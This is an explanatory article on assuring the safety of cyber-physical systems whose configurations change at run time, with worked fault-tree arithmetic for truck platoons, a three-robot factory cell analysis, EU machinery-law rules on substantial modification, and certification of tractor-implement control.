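# Assuring the dependability of cyber-physical systems whose configurations cannot be listed in advance

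## Why safety analysis needs to know the configuration

In a cyber-physical system, software senses and acts on physical things. Examples include cars with automatic braking, delivery drones and assembly-line robots. *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Khan, Beena and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into five layers: perception, communication, computation, control and actuation. Sensors take readings, networks send them to computers, the computers estimate what is happening, a controller picks a response, and motors or brakes carry it out. The sensors then register the resulting physical change, and the loop repeats.

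For most of the history of cyber-physical systems, engineers built them as closed products, each with a parts list and a wiring diagram. Increasingly, these products also connect to one another in service. Trucks form platoons, which are columns that drive with short gaps under automatic control, and a tractor takes commands from the implement it pulls. In an open system, independently built members may join or leave during operation. *Living Safety Arguments for Open Systems* (Cârlan, 2017) describes a general shift to open systems from closed ones, whose borders and behaviour engineers could settle in advance.

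A system's configuration is the set of components or member systems present at a given moment, their roles and states, and the connections between them. Established safety analysis starts from a configuration.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

Dependability is the justified expectation that a system will deliver its service. It covers safety, reliability, availability and security, and a system can have some of these properties without the others. A truck that will not start is safe, but it doesn't deliver its service. A web server that reboots for a second every hour is available nearly all the time, but nobody would accept a brake controller that did the same.

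A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A truck driving too close to the one in front is in a hazardous state, even if it usually doesn't crash. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. They use this rating to assign an integrity level, which determines how rigorously they must meet the corresponding safety requirement. In ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the levels run from A to D, with D the strictest. They depend on how severe the injuries could be, how often the dangerous driving situation arises, and whether a driver could still control the vehicle.

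Safety analysts mainly use two techniques to find causes. In a failure mode and effects analysis, a team goes through the components one at a time, lists the ways each can fail, and works forwards to the effects. Fault tree analysis, which Bell Telephone Laboratories developed in 1961 for the launch control system of the Minuteman missile, starts from a hazard and traces it back to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. An OR gate in the tree means that any one of several causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them must occur together.

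Engineers usually need both techniques, because the forward analysis handles combinations of failures badly and a fault tree cannot be used to find a hazard that nobody has named. The results then go into a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

### Where the configuration comes in

Engineers need to know the configuration from the start of safety analysis, when they identify hazards. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) gives the example of an electric car with a separate motor on each rear wheel. Analysts who examine each motor alone are unlikely to notice that unequal torques from the two motors would twist the car sideways. Similarly, a bad radio message could make a truck run into its platoon leader, a hazard that does not exist for a truck driving alone. The configuration also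 affects how engineers grade a hazard, because a driver with two seconds of headway may be able to correct a fault that a driver ten metres behind the next trailer cannot.

Next, engineers trace failures across connections. In *Analyzing Self-healing Operations in Mechatronic Systems*, Priesterjahn (2013) describes a speed sensor failure in RailCab, a system of driverless rail vehicles that form convoys on demand. The sensor's wrong value passes through a plausibility check and an evaluation unit to the speed controller, which sets the wrong acceleration, and the distance to the next vehicle drifts. The vehicle can repair itself by replacing the whole sensor branch with satellite-based measurement. If the swap happens 40 time units after the system detects the error, the bad value is still in the evaluation unit and is removed with it. At 90 units, the value has already reached the speed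 controller, which is not replaced, and the hazard occurs. The parts, fault and repair are the same in both cases, so an analyst needs to know the failure's route and how fast it travels to tell them apart.

The analyst then checks that the failures in the tree are independent, because redundancy adds little safety if one event can disable both copies. *Combination of component fault trees and Markov chains* (2021) gives the example of a controller with two redundant processors and one common power supply. The wiring diagram shows that a power supply failure would stop both processors, which removes most of the safety margin that the second processor seems to add.

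Finally, engineers break a goal such as "keep a safe distance" into requirements, allocate these to the radar, the radio and the brakes, and give each an integrity level. ISO 26262 lets them split a strict requirement between two redundant components and build each to a lower integrity level, provided that the two are sufficiently independent. They can only do this if they know which components will share the requirement.

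Trapp summarises the idea behind the standards as certifying only what engineers completely know and understand, and calls it reasonable. In practice, engineers must determine every interaction between hardware and software and consider the operating modes of their own system and every collaborating system, but they cannot do this for a system that does not exist yet.

### One fault tree, worked

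In *A Runtime Safety Analysis Concept for Open Adaptive Systems*, Kabir, Sorokos and colleagues (2019) study a platoon with one leader and one follower. The follower must keep its distance d at or above a safe minimum, but it saves fuel by staying close to that minimum. The arithmetic here uses a simplified version of their platoon and illustrative probabilities, which all refer to the same hour of driving.

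Suppose the follower loses its safe distance only if its own radar fails and the speed message from its partner is wrong. The radar fails with probability 1 in 10,000, and the message is wrong with probability 1 in 1,000. The two causes meet at an AND gate, and if they are independent their probabilities multiply:

P(distance lost) = 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/10,000,000

Engineers also use a tree to find its minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the hazard. This tree has one, which contains two events, so no single failure can cause the hazard.

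Now replace the partner with a truck that nobody has analysed. The probability of a wrong message could be anything up to 1, so the most an engineer can claim is that the hazard is no more likely than a radar failure:

P(distance lost) ≤ 1/10,000

That bound is a thousand times higher. The new truck may be excellent, perhaps better than the old one, but the engineer cannot assume so without evidence. If the platoon had to stay below 1 in a million, the known pair's bound would be ten times below the limit and the unknown pair's would be a hundred times above it.

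Knowing the partner's failure rate does not settle the matter either. Suppose both trucks carry radar units with the same software, and the partner uses its radar to correct its own speed estimate. A defect that some tunnel wall triggers could then blind the follower and corrupt the message at the same moment. Give this shared fault a probability of 1 in 100,000:

P(distance lost) ≈ 1/100,000 + 1/10,000,000 ≈ 1/99,000

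The hazard is now about a hundred times likelier than first calculated, and the shared fault accounts for nearly all of that probability. Making the radar ten times more reliable in every other respect would barely reduce it. The fault tree also has a second cut set, containing a single event. Neither truck's datasheet would show that the fault is shared. Someone has to compare the two designs, which requires knowing which two trucks will meet.

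The bound of 1 in 10,000 holds even with a shared fault, as long as the radar figure counts every cause of radar failure. But it also depends on the structure of the fault tree. If the follower's software let the partner's message override the radar, a wrong message alone would be enough to cause the hazard. The AND gate would become an OR gate, and the hazard would have a probability of roughly 1 in 900 with the known partner and no useful bound with an unknown one.

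A following truck can always decline to cooperate. In the design by Kabir and colleagues, a truck that cannot verify its safety conditions drops out of cooperative driving and relies on its own sensors. This fallback is sensible, but it gives up the short gap between trucks that was the reason for the platoon. Engineers lack the justification they would need to let the trucks cooperate and keep that gap.

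### Fault trees in pieces

The tree could be built from parts. Each maker would supply a partial tree for its own product, and whoever needs the full tree would join the pieces. Engineers have had methods for this for two decades.

One is HiP-HOPS, short for Hierarchically Performed Hazard Origin and Propagation Studies. *Failure Mode Reasoning in Model Based Safety Analysis* (2020) describes its three phases. Engineers first model the system's components and the data connections between them by hand, and attach a description of how each component fails. The tool then works back from the system's outputs to its inputs, joining the local descriptions into fault trees. Finally, it analyses the trees and lists the minimal cut sets.

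The other method is the component fault tree, which Kaiser, Liggesmeyer and Mäckel (2003) proposed in *A New Component Concept for Fault Trees*. Each component gets its own small tree, with ports through which failures enter and leave. Engineers at Siemens and Bosch tried the method on two anonymised industrial systems, and Höfig, Joanni and colleagues (2018) report in *Model-Based Reliability and Safety* that it helped most on a control system with two channels that could take over from each other. The ordinary fault tree for that system was hard to get right, but the component version confined nearly all of the difficulty to one part, a switch. The evidence comes from experience on two projects and includes no measurements, and the engineers concede that it is hard to prove one modelling technique better than another.

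They warn that copying a component's tree into a new system without considering its changed surroundings "can be very risky". They also warn that duplicating the tree of a redundant component is unsafe without a separate search for common causes of failure.

Both methods still need the final architecture. The partial tree for a truck's speed controller might record that its output is wrong if its input is wrong or its processor fails. An analyst cannot fill in the input term until someone connects the input to a particular source, and a tool that works backwards along connections cannot start without any. *ALFRED* (2021) adds that engineers must model all dependencies between components, through ports or something similar, before they can analyse the system as a whole. The shared radar defect does not pass through a port, so an analyst could join two correct partial trees, multiply their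 failure probabilities, and get 1 in 10 million without accounting for the defect.

Trapp thinks modular analysis could in principle let the trucks join their fault trees themselves when they meet. When a member leaves, the system replaces its model with the newcomer's and runs the analysis again. There are two obstacles. The makers must classify failures identically, or an output labelled "late" in one model will not match an input labelled "outdated" in another. And for software, which rarely has a meaningful failure rate, the analysis usually produces a list of cut sets that an expert has to interpret. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes a related idea, in which a self-adaptive system uses live data to update trees that combine attacks and faults, because building large trees by hand is error-prone and infeasible.

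### Three difficulties in one phrase

Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2015) give the standard statement of the problem in *WAP: Digital Dependability Identities*. They write that cyber-physical systems form when smaller systems combine into temporary configurations, which later dissolve and give way to others. The configurations that may arise over a lifetime are "unknown and potentially infinite", but the available techniques are applied at design time, before release, and require known configurations.

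Two years later, several of the same researchers repeated the statement for DEIS, an EU-funded project whose partners included Siemens, General Motors and the engineering company AVL. In *DEIS*, Armengaud, Macher and colleagues (2017) name autonomous cars, drone swarms and networks of telehealth devices as systems whose dependability nobody could assure at the time. They add that a group may behave in ways that are hard to predict from its members' behaviour. One of the project's cases was an app that helps cancer specialists make treatment decisions and would connect to different hospitals' record systems.

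These researchers were introducing a remedy, so they had reason to make the gap look large. But it has not closed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) still lists this as an open research question: which assumptions and evidence does a tool change, a hardware replacement or a controller update invalidate?

The phrase "unknown and potentially infinite" conflates problems that need different solutions. A system is dynamic if its active configuration changes during operation. It has unknown members if some were not known at design time. It is unbounded if its size has no upper limit.

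A system's configurations can be dynamic, unknown or unbounded, and a method that addresses one of these properties may not address the other two. The platoon of Kabir and colleagues is only dynamic. They assume that engineers can foresee every state the follower may be in, six in their example, so only its current state has to be determined at run time. A trailer from a company founded next year, hitched once and never removed, is unknown but hardly dynamic. A swarm of identical robots may be unbounded even though its designers know every member perfectly.

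Even a dynamic system with known members and a firm size limit can defeat a list. Take 20 truck models and allow platoons of one to five trucks, with repeats. Order matters, because a heavy truck behind a light one needs more room to stop than the reverse. The number of ordered platoons is

20 + 20² + 20³ + 20⁴ + 20⁵ = 20 + 400 + 8,000 + 160,000 + 3,200,000 = 3,368,420

Schneider and colleagues mention that a company may have to assure more than a thousand variants of a powertrain control system in a year. At a thousand a year, assuring all the platoons would take over 3,000 years. The comparison is loose, since variants of one product share most of their analysis. The main problem is how fast the number of platoons grows, since a single new truck model adds 919,885. The count also excludes differences in load, software version and brake wear.

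It may not be necessary to analyse every configuration. If each truck's safety depended only on the truck directly ahead, 400 ordered pairs would cover everything, and a new model would add just 41. This would greatly reduce the work, but a small error in the first gap can grow as it passes down the column, so that the fifth truck brakes far harder than the second. Engineers therefore have to establish that the platoon is string stable, meaning that such errors do not grow, before they can treat pairs as enough. Analysing pairs also does not solve the problem of unknown members, because it still takes data about both trucks.

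*Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* (Kabir and Papadopoulos, 2020) claims that a traffic system of connected cars and smart infrastructure has no finite set of configurations. This is strictly false for platoons with a size limit and a fixed catalogue of models, as the sum shows, but 3 million configurations are still too many for an engineer to analyse one by one before a deadline.

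### Nobody in charge of the whole

A car's maker decides what the car as a whole must not do, breaks this down into requirements for suppliers, assembles the parts and is responsible for the result. No one has this role in a platoon of trucks from four companies. Kabir and Papadopoulos call this arrangement a heterarchy, meaning that its members have no fixed ranking, and point out that both the standards and most current research assume a hierarchy. Engineers can express a car's safety as a set of duties for its components, but for a whole transport system they have no single starting point for assigning duties.

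Nobody is responsible for the top event of the fault tree. The follower's maker can analyse the radar well, and the leader's maker can do the same for the speed message, but neither has the job of finding the defect that their products share. Trapp adds that when systems integrate themselves at run time, no human expert makes the final check, which Trapp considers essential to public acceptance of new technology.

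It is debatable how much of the gap is due to institutions rather than engineering. The European Train Control System also joins equipment from different vendors, and Armengaud and colleagues describe how its specification assigns particular hazards and tolerable hazard rates to the on-board and trackside units. A standard for platoons could partly do the same by fixing the duties of a leader and a follower before anyone knew which trucks would fill those roles. Nobody would yet be responsible for a particular group of trucks on a particular evening, however, and the railway has the advantage that its specification covers only two kinds of partner.

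### How much reasoning to move to run time

If the configuration becomes known only when the member systems connect, some of the safety reasoning cannot be done before then. Armengaud and colleagues, following Trapp, order the options by how much of the engineers' work they transfer to the machines.

Certificates at run time are the lowest level. Human experts complete the safety case at design time but leave certain conditions open, and the systems check those conditions when they connect. The conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is the developed version of this approach. A certificate might allow a truck to follow at a short gap only while its partner guarantees speed data of a given integrity level and messages arrive quickly enough. This approach handles what the DEIS researchers call known unknowns, which are questions that engineers foresaw but could not answer at design time.

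At the next level up, the system carries the safety case itself, including the argument and the evidence. Suppose a truck gets new tyres, and the braking tests in its safety case no longer apply. The truck could repeat a brake test that engineers had defined beforehand, or switch to another argument that does not need the result, perhaps by keeping a longer gap to the vehicle ahead. The truck does not change the safety goals or the tests that people wrote.

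At a still higher level, the system may change the tests themselves. It could write new test cases, alter the criteria for passing, or rework its fault trees after a change that no engineer anticipated, an "unknown unknown". Ensuring safety is much harder at this level. Engineers must already show that a test tool gives correct results before they may rely on it at design time. Trapp observes that showing this for a tool that tests at run time is sometimes harder than proving the safety of the system under test.

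At the top level, the requirements themselves change, so the system would have to revise its hazard analysis. It would have to recognise a new kind of danger, judge how serious it is, set a new safety goal, and produce every argument and test that supports that goal. Armengaud and colleagues called this "today hardly conceivable" in 2017. Even human analysts tend to miss the hazard in the car with two rear motors if they look at one motor at a time.

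Trapp expects safety authorities to be less accepting of systems as their flexibility rises, but notes that this qualitative estimate was not based on practical experience. Trapp therefore advises leaving as much as possible to human experts at design time. Every system would present a certificate to its partners, regardless of its internal methods, and only the few modules that need the more ambitious methods would use them. DEIS provided a common format for the information needed for such checks, called the digital dependability identity. It is a machine-readable model that stays with a system throughout its life.

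Kabir and Papadopoulos object that contracts written in advance work mostly where engineers can foresee all the configurations, which they cannot do in open traffic. The objection is weaker than it looks for unforeseen trucks, because a certificate only has to state what a partner must guarantee, and a truck model designed ten years later can provide the same guarantee. It is much stronger for unforeseen interactions. If nobody foresaw that two trucks might share a radar defect, no certificate will contain a condition about it, and both trucks can meet every condition while the real risk is a hundred times the calculated one.

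## A factory cell whose robots swap tasks

Kabir and Papadopoulos doubt that contracts written in advance can cover open traffic. They illustrate their alternative on a much smaller system, a production cell where three robots drill a hole in each workpiece, insert a screw and tighten it, always in that order. Each robot carries all three tools but can use only one at a time, and changing tools is slow. A single robot could do the whole job, but not fast enough, so each robot takes one task and driverless carts move the workpieces between them.

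If the drill on Robot 1 broke, a conventional cell would stop until a technician came. In this cell, a controller can have Robots 1 and 3 swap tasks, so that Robot 3 drills and Robot 1 tightens, and reroute the carts.

### One condition and three verdicts

Kabir and Papadopoulos check one condition that every acceptable arrangement of the robots must meet: the cell can process a workpiece in the order drill, insert, tighten. A condition that must hold throughout operation is called an invariant. Engineers who use one don't have to describe correct behaviour separately for each arrangement or say in advance which robot will do what.

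The check runs on a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of values that feeds into it. Each robot has its own model, a digital dependability identity, which reports which of its tools work. With three tools that either work or don't, a robot has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 capability states. The cell's network combines the three reports with the tasks that the controller has assigned, computes whether each robot can do its task, and gives one of three verdicts:

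- **S1, safe as configured:** the invariant holds with the current assignment.
- **S2, safe after reconfiguration:** the invariant fails, but another assignment would restore it.
- **S3, stop:** no assignment would restore it.

Kabir and Papadopoulos ran a number of hypothetical scenarios and had space to print six. Each entry below gives the robot's working tools, then its assigned task.

| Test | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Verdict |
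|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all; drill | all; insert | all; tighten | S1 |
| 2 | drill, tighten; drill | insert; insert | insert, tighten; tighten | S1 |
| 3 | drill, tighten; insert | all; tighten | tighten; drill | S2 |
| 4 | tighten; insert | drill, insert; drill | tighten; tighten | S3 |
| 5 | drill, insert; tighten | drill, tighten; drill | insert; insert | S2 |
| 6 | insert, tighten; tighten | none; insert | all; drill | S3 |

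All six verdicts are correct, and a reader can check them by hand. In test 5, only Robot 1 cannot do its task, but the repair reassigns two robots. Robot 1 takes over drilling from Robot 2, which switches to tightening. In test 4, each kind of tool still works on at least one robot, but Robots 1 and 3 can only tighten, so Robot 2 would have to both drill and insert.

The tests don't show why the cell needs a Bayesian network, because every input is known for certain and a lookup table would give the same answers. A network becomes useful when the evidence is doubtful, for example when a sensor sometimes reports a broken drill as working. Kabir and Papadopoulos present handling uncertainty as the difference between their approach and earlier run-time certification, but none of the six tests includes any uncertainty. With uncertain inputs, someone would also have to decide how probable S1 must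 be for the cell to keep running. If each of the three assigned tools has a 95% probability of working, and the three are independent, the probability of S1 is only about 86%.

The word "safe" is also misleading, because the invariant doesn't cover hazards such as a robot arm striking a technician or a rerouted cart crossing a walkway. A cell that cannot finish a workpiece is unavailable, but it doesn't hurt anyone. The network covers only part of the invariant, because the order of the steps depends on the carts, and the variables that Kabir and Papadopoulos describe concern only the robots. S1 therefore means that working robots cover all three tasks.

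### Counting all the states

Each of the three robots has 8 capability states, so the cell has 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 states, few enough to sort them all. In the assignment from test 1, Robot 1 drills, Robot 2 inserts and Robot 3 tightens.

The cell is safe as configured if the three assigned tools work. Each of the other six may work or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 such states.

The states that require a stop fall into three groups:

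- At least one robot has no working tool. A robot has 7 states with at least one working tool, so 7³ = 343 cell states contain no useless robot, and the other 512 − 343 = 169 do.
- Every robot has a working tool, but one kind of tool is broken on all three. If all the drills are broken, each robot can insert, tighten or do both, which gives 3³ = 27 states. The three kinds of tool give 81. Three of these states lack two kinds of tool, so the sum counts them twice, and the correct total is 78.
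- Every robot has a working tool and every kind works somewhere, but two robots can do only the same single task, as in test 4. There are 3 choices for the remaining robot and 3 for the shared task, and the remaining robot may or may not be able to do the shared task as well. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

No assignment works in 169 + 78 + 18 = **265** of the 512 states. Another 64 states need no change. In the remaining 512 − 265 − 64 = **183**, the controller can restore the invariant by reassigning tasks.

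The counts are the same for each of the six possible assignments, since the robots are identical. With 512 states under each assignment, there are 6 × 512 = 3,072 cases. The published tests cover six of these, though any laptop can check them all in a moment.

The list also shows, as the tests do not, that in 96 of the 265 stop states every kind of tool still works on at least one robot. The cell must stop in those states because of the timing requirement, but it could still finish workpieces if its owner accepted slower production.

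### The same cell, fourteen years earlier

In 2020, Kabir and Papadopoulos took the cell from *Safety and Dependability Analysis of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2006). In that paper, Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif analysed the cell at design time with a model checker, a program that explores every state a finite model can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. Their model included the carts and the workpieces as well as the robots.

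They specified in logic what any acceptable method of reassigning tasks must achieve, but did not program one. The method must cover all three tasks and give the carts suitable routes, and it must not rely on a broken tool as long as some working assignment exists. Assuming the method meets this specification, they proved that every workpiece leaving the cell has gone through all three steps in the right order. A programmer who later writes the controller only has to show that it meets the specification.

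Güdemann and colleagues also looked for the smallest combinations of failures that stop the cell, the equivalent of minimal cut sets in a fault tree. An ordinary search is misleading for a system that repairs itself, because it counts any failure that interrupts production, even briefly. By that standard, the loss of any one of the nine tools is critical. They therefore counted a combination only if it can leave the cell permanently unable to work. Under this definition, six minimal combinations consist of three broken tools, either all the tools on one robot or the same tool on all three robots. Another nine consist of four broken tools, where two robots have each lost the same two. All 265 stop states contain at least one of these 15 combinations.

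Kabir and Papadopoulos estimate how much the swapping helps. If each tool is broken for about one hour a week, the probability that it is broken at any moment is roughly 0.006. One broken tool stops a conventional cell, but the adaptive cell stops only when at least three are broken, so the most likely combination of faults that stops it is almost 28,000 times less probable. They then assume that reassignment also fails for one hour every two weeks, perhaps because of a network fault. One broken tool and a failed reassignment are now enough to stop the cell, and the improvement drops to a factor of 336. Most of the remaining risk comes from the controller, which is outside the scope of their paper, so their S2 verdict shows that a working assignment exists but not that the cell will reach it.

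Kabir and Papadopoulos say their example shows that the approach can help assure the cell "even in the absence of the prior knowledge about any particular configuration". This is true in the narrow sense that nobody has to predict which tools will be broken at a given time. But the cell, though dynamic, is bounded and has no unknown members. Its designers know every state it can be in, so engineers could analyse it in full before release, and did so in 2006.

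The network depends on that knowledge. Its tables contain the eight states of a known robot and the three tasks, but have no entry for a fourth robot with a glue dispenser. The example supports a more modest claim, that software can recognise at run time which foreseen state a system is in and respond accordingly. That is useful, but it doesn't answer the objection that Kabir and Papadopoulos raise against contracts. They also propose agents that detect when their own models no longer match reality, suspend certification and repair the models with machine learning. These ideas address unforeseen configurations, but the cell doesn't use them, and Kabir and Papadopoulos describe the work as being at an early stage.

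### When the list gets too long

Listing every state is feasible here because the cell is tiny. A cell with n robots, each carrying n tools, has 2^(n²) capability states. The times below assume a computer that checks a million states a second.

| Robots and tools per robot | States | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | under a millisecond |
| 5 | about 34 million | 34 seconds |
| 6 | about 69 billion | 19 hours |
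| 7 | about 563 trillion | 18 years |

Güdemann and colleagues give the same warning about testing every set of failures by brute force. They reduce the work by skipping larger sets that contain a known critical combination, since that combination stays critical when more tools break.

Engineers don't need to list every configuration to check whether the robots can cover the tasks. Hall's marriage theorem, a 1935 result in combinatorics, implies that for any number of robots, a valid assignment exists exactly when every group of tasks has at least as many robots that can do one or more of them as there are tasks in the group. At run time, a standard matching algorithm can quickly find an assignment for the current state, even with hundreds of robots.

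Few safety questions have such a simple structure, however. Whether two arms can collide depends on their positions and speeds, and whether a part overheats depends on what happened to it earlier. Each extra variable multiplies the number of states. Even adding "worn" as a third condition for each tool raises the three-robot cell's state count from 512 to 3⁹ = 19,683. And if a future robot's tools are unknown, engineers can't list the states at all.

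### Analysing the layout on the table

Another option is to analyse only the current configuration and repeat the analysis when the configuration changes. In *Constructing Dependability Analysis Models of Reconfigurable Production Systems*, Marussy and Majzik (2018) proposed updating the analysis models along with the architecture model, so that a system's operation is modelled as a sequence of phases, each with a different structure.

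*From Classical to Advanced Risk Methods* (Morozov, Fabarisov and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstrator that lets people try something similar by hand. The team built it at the University of Stuttgart with BAuA, Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, and presented it at the European safety conference ESREL in 2025. Small boxes with screens represent the storage units, mounters, soldering stations and output of a circuit-board assembly line. The user arranges the boxes on a table and gives each one a low, medium or high setting. Higher settings cost more but make failure less likely. An overhead camera captures the layout, and a computer builds a risk model from it and recalculates the results after every change.

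Morozov and colleagues set three tasks of increasing difficulty and used a different method for each. The first was to assemble a board on a line with spare mounters and spare suppliers, and they modelled this task with a fault tree. The tree represents redundancy easily and shows where another spare would help, but it cannot represent two branches of a line working in parallel.

For the second task they used a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places at random times. A token might stand for a component waiting for assembly, or for the healthy state of a machine. A failure removes the machine's health token, which returns later if the failure is temporary. The computer can then calculate the probability that the line jams or produces a given number of boards.

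The third task concerned errors that spread. Soldering heats the board, so a fault at that station can leave the board hot enough to burn someone. Morozov and colleagues modelled how such errors spread with an error-propagation graph, which records both the order of the steps and the flow of data or parts between them. They then applied probabilistic model checking, which computes the probability of a given outcome across the model's states.

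| Method | Handled | Struggled with | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | Redundancy, with little input data or expertise | Parallel processes, process failures, several failure modes per machine | Seconds |
| Stochastic Petri net | Parallel branches, temporary and permanent failures | Custom risk measures; the number of states can explode | Minutes |
| Error-propagation graph with probabilistic model checking | Spreading errors, physical effects such as heat, custom risk measures | Needs expert modellers and a probability for every event; the number of states can explode | Minutes to hours |

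Morozov and colleagues conclude that engineers should combine the methods. Their ranking of the three methods deserves some caution because it rests mainly on their judgement. They did not compare the methods on the same task, they report no measured accuracy, and Morozov helped to develop the top-rated method, the error-propagation graph. Their two summary tables also differ slightly, with Petri nets rated no higher than fault trees for reconfigurable systems in one and higher in the other.

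Running times matter more here because a line can wait a few seconds for a new fault tree before it restarts, but an analysis that takes hours would defeat the purpose of quick reconfiguration. The method that captures the most hazards is therefore the hardest to use when the line is reconfigured. The demonstrator also depends on a fixed catalogue of machine types. Its camera can read an untried layout only because each box carries a code for a machine type whose failure behaviour the engineers have already described.

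### When a changed machine needs a new assessment

A factory owner also needs to know when a change to the cell reopens its legal approval. In the EU, the rules are in *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, as a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document confirms.

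The regulation counts a group of machines as one machine if someone arranges and controls them to work as an integral whole. The cell therefore has a manufacturer who is responsible for all of it, including the interactions between robots and carts, which is more than a platoon of trucks from four companies has. (Road vehicles are outside the regulation.)

A change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets all of these conditions:

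- Someone makes it, by physical or digital means, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that make it necessary to modify the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong.

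Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. They must assess the machine's conformity again and declare, on their sole responsibility, that it complies. For some high-risk categories, an independent body must take part in the assessment. Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. According to the regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, repairs that don't affect compliance are not substantial modifications, and nobody has to repeat tests on the unaffected machines in an assembly.

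A planned task swap doesn't meet the second condition, so it isn't a substantial modification. The manufacturer must still analyse it before the sale. According to the recitals, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software updates and any intended evolution in the machine's behaviour as it operates with varying autonomy. For the three-robot cell, the 512 states would be a good starting point for that assessment, but the manufacturer would have to add the dangers to people that the invariant doesn't cover.

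An unplanned change is not automatically substantial either. Suppose the owner adds a robot that dispenses hot glue. If the existing fence and its interlocks protect everyone from it, the owner does not become the manufacturer. The owner does become the manufacturer if the robot creates a burn hazard that calls for a new light curtain, and connecting the curtain means modifying the safety control system.

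It is less clear how specific a manufacturer's foresight has to be. The definition sets no level of detail, so a manual that lets the robots exchange any tasks may or may not count as foreseeing the one exchange that sends a cart across a walkway. Official guidance doesn't yet help. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page that the safety-software company last updated on 11 November 2026, the European Commission has released four chapters of its guide, on cybersecurity and control systems, seating, vibration and overhead power lines. The page adds that a working group has substantial modification on its list and that the Commission expects to publish the full guide by the end of the year. Officials confirmed in April, at the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), that the guide will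 not be binding.

Germany has had an official reading of "substantial modification" since 2015, set out in BAuA's *Interpretation Paper "Substantial Modification to Machinery"*, but it was written for the old directive. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, that directive said little about which changes counted and left national bodies, manufacturers and consultants to judge for themselves.

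The regulation also assigns the duties that follow a substantial modification to the "natural or legal person" who carries it out. This rule works when an engineer installs a robot. If a controller adopts an arrangement that its manufacturer never foresaw, the duties might fall on the factory's owner or the software supplier, and it is unclear from the definition which of them is responsible.

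## Conditional safety certificates for tractors and implements from different makers

One manufacturer knows every robot in a factory cell, but a farmer who hitches one company's baler to another company's tractor may create a combination that neither company has tested. The baler may then control the tractor.

An implement is a machine that a tractor pulls or carries. With tractor implement management (TIM), the implement can control the tractor's speed, steering, hydraulic valves and power take-off, the rotating shaft through which the tractor's engine drives the implement. The implement takes control because its sensors measure how the work is going. A round baler, for example, picks up a swath, which is a row of cut hay or straw, and rolls it into a bale. The tractor should slow down where the swath is thick, and it has to stop when the bale is full so that the baler can eject it. In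 Schneider and colleagues' example, a scanner on the front of the tractor also locates the swath, and the baler steers the tractor along it.

Suppose the market offers 50 tractor models, 40 balers, 10 operator terminals and 5 scanners. That makes 2,000 pairs of tractor and baler and 100,000 complete combinations, and each new tractor model adds 2,000 more combinations. Nobody could analyse them all, so the TIM products on sale in 2015 worked only for particular pairs of tractor and implement that their makers had analysed together.

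### What the industry body certifies

Farmers can now combine tractors and implements from different brands. The Agricultural Industry Electronics Foundation (AEF), an association of manufacturers, finished its protocols and test procedures for Tractor Implement Management (TIM) in 2019. Future Farming's *Growing number of brands get AEF TIM certification* (2020) lists early certified products, including Deutz-Fahr and Kubota tractors and Krone and Kubota balers.

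According to AEF's *The implement controls the tractor (TIM)*, a test laboratory checks that a product follows AEF's guidelines and ISO 11783, the international standard for communication between tractors and implements. If the product passes, AEF issues a digital certificate, and the laboratory or the manufacturer tests the product again with the certificate and final software installed. When a tractor and an implement first connect, they check each other's certificates and exchange a shared key, which they check again at every start. If a check fails, TIM stays off.

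Manufacturers certify each product once rather than once for every possible partner. For example, 50 tractors and 40 balers would need 90 certifications instead of 2,000. A tractor can also work with a baler that did not exist when the tractor left the factory.

The check establishes that the machine at the other end of the cable is a genuine, tested product that uses the protocol correctly. Products must also meet the safety standards, but AEF's declaration agreement makes the manufacturers alone responsible for this. As AEF describes it, the check doesn't compare how rigorously the two makers guarded against a particular failure. The result is also the same whether the machines are in a remote field or beside a school.

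A scheme that applies the same rule everywhere has to be cautious everywhere. In 2020, a certified baler could stop the tractor, open its own tailgate and vary the tractor's speed along an uneven swath, but legislation restricted it from setting the tractor in motion again. Schneider and colleagues had built their 2015 example around this restart function, using a conditional safety certificate (ConSert) that would allow a restart in some circumstances but not in others.

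### Certification that finishes in the field

The idea goes back to John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. Rushby (2007), in *Just-in-Time Certification*, pointed out that the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only whole airplanes, engines and propellers, so an operating system cannot get a certificate that holds for every aircraft that uses it. A year later, Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed that engineers write parts of a safety case as theorems:

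A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, system S provably meets requirement R. Engineers do the proof once, at design time. Software can then check some of the assumptions while the system operates.

Rushby concentrated on assumptions because certified flight software rarely deviates from its requirements, and experience suggested that when it does fail, the main cause is a broken assumption. Rushby meant the checks to add to design-time assurance and did not suggest that they could replace it.

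Some assumptions cannot be checked this way. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth began to pitch wildly because its autopilot was following essentially random data. The unit supplying the data had restarted with two faulty accelerometers, but its software assumed that at most one would be faulty. Rushby notes that a monitor could not have checked this assumption directly, because it is not always possible to tell which component is faulty.

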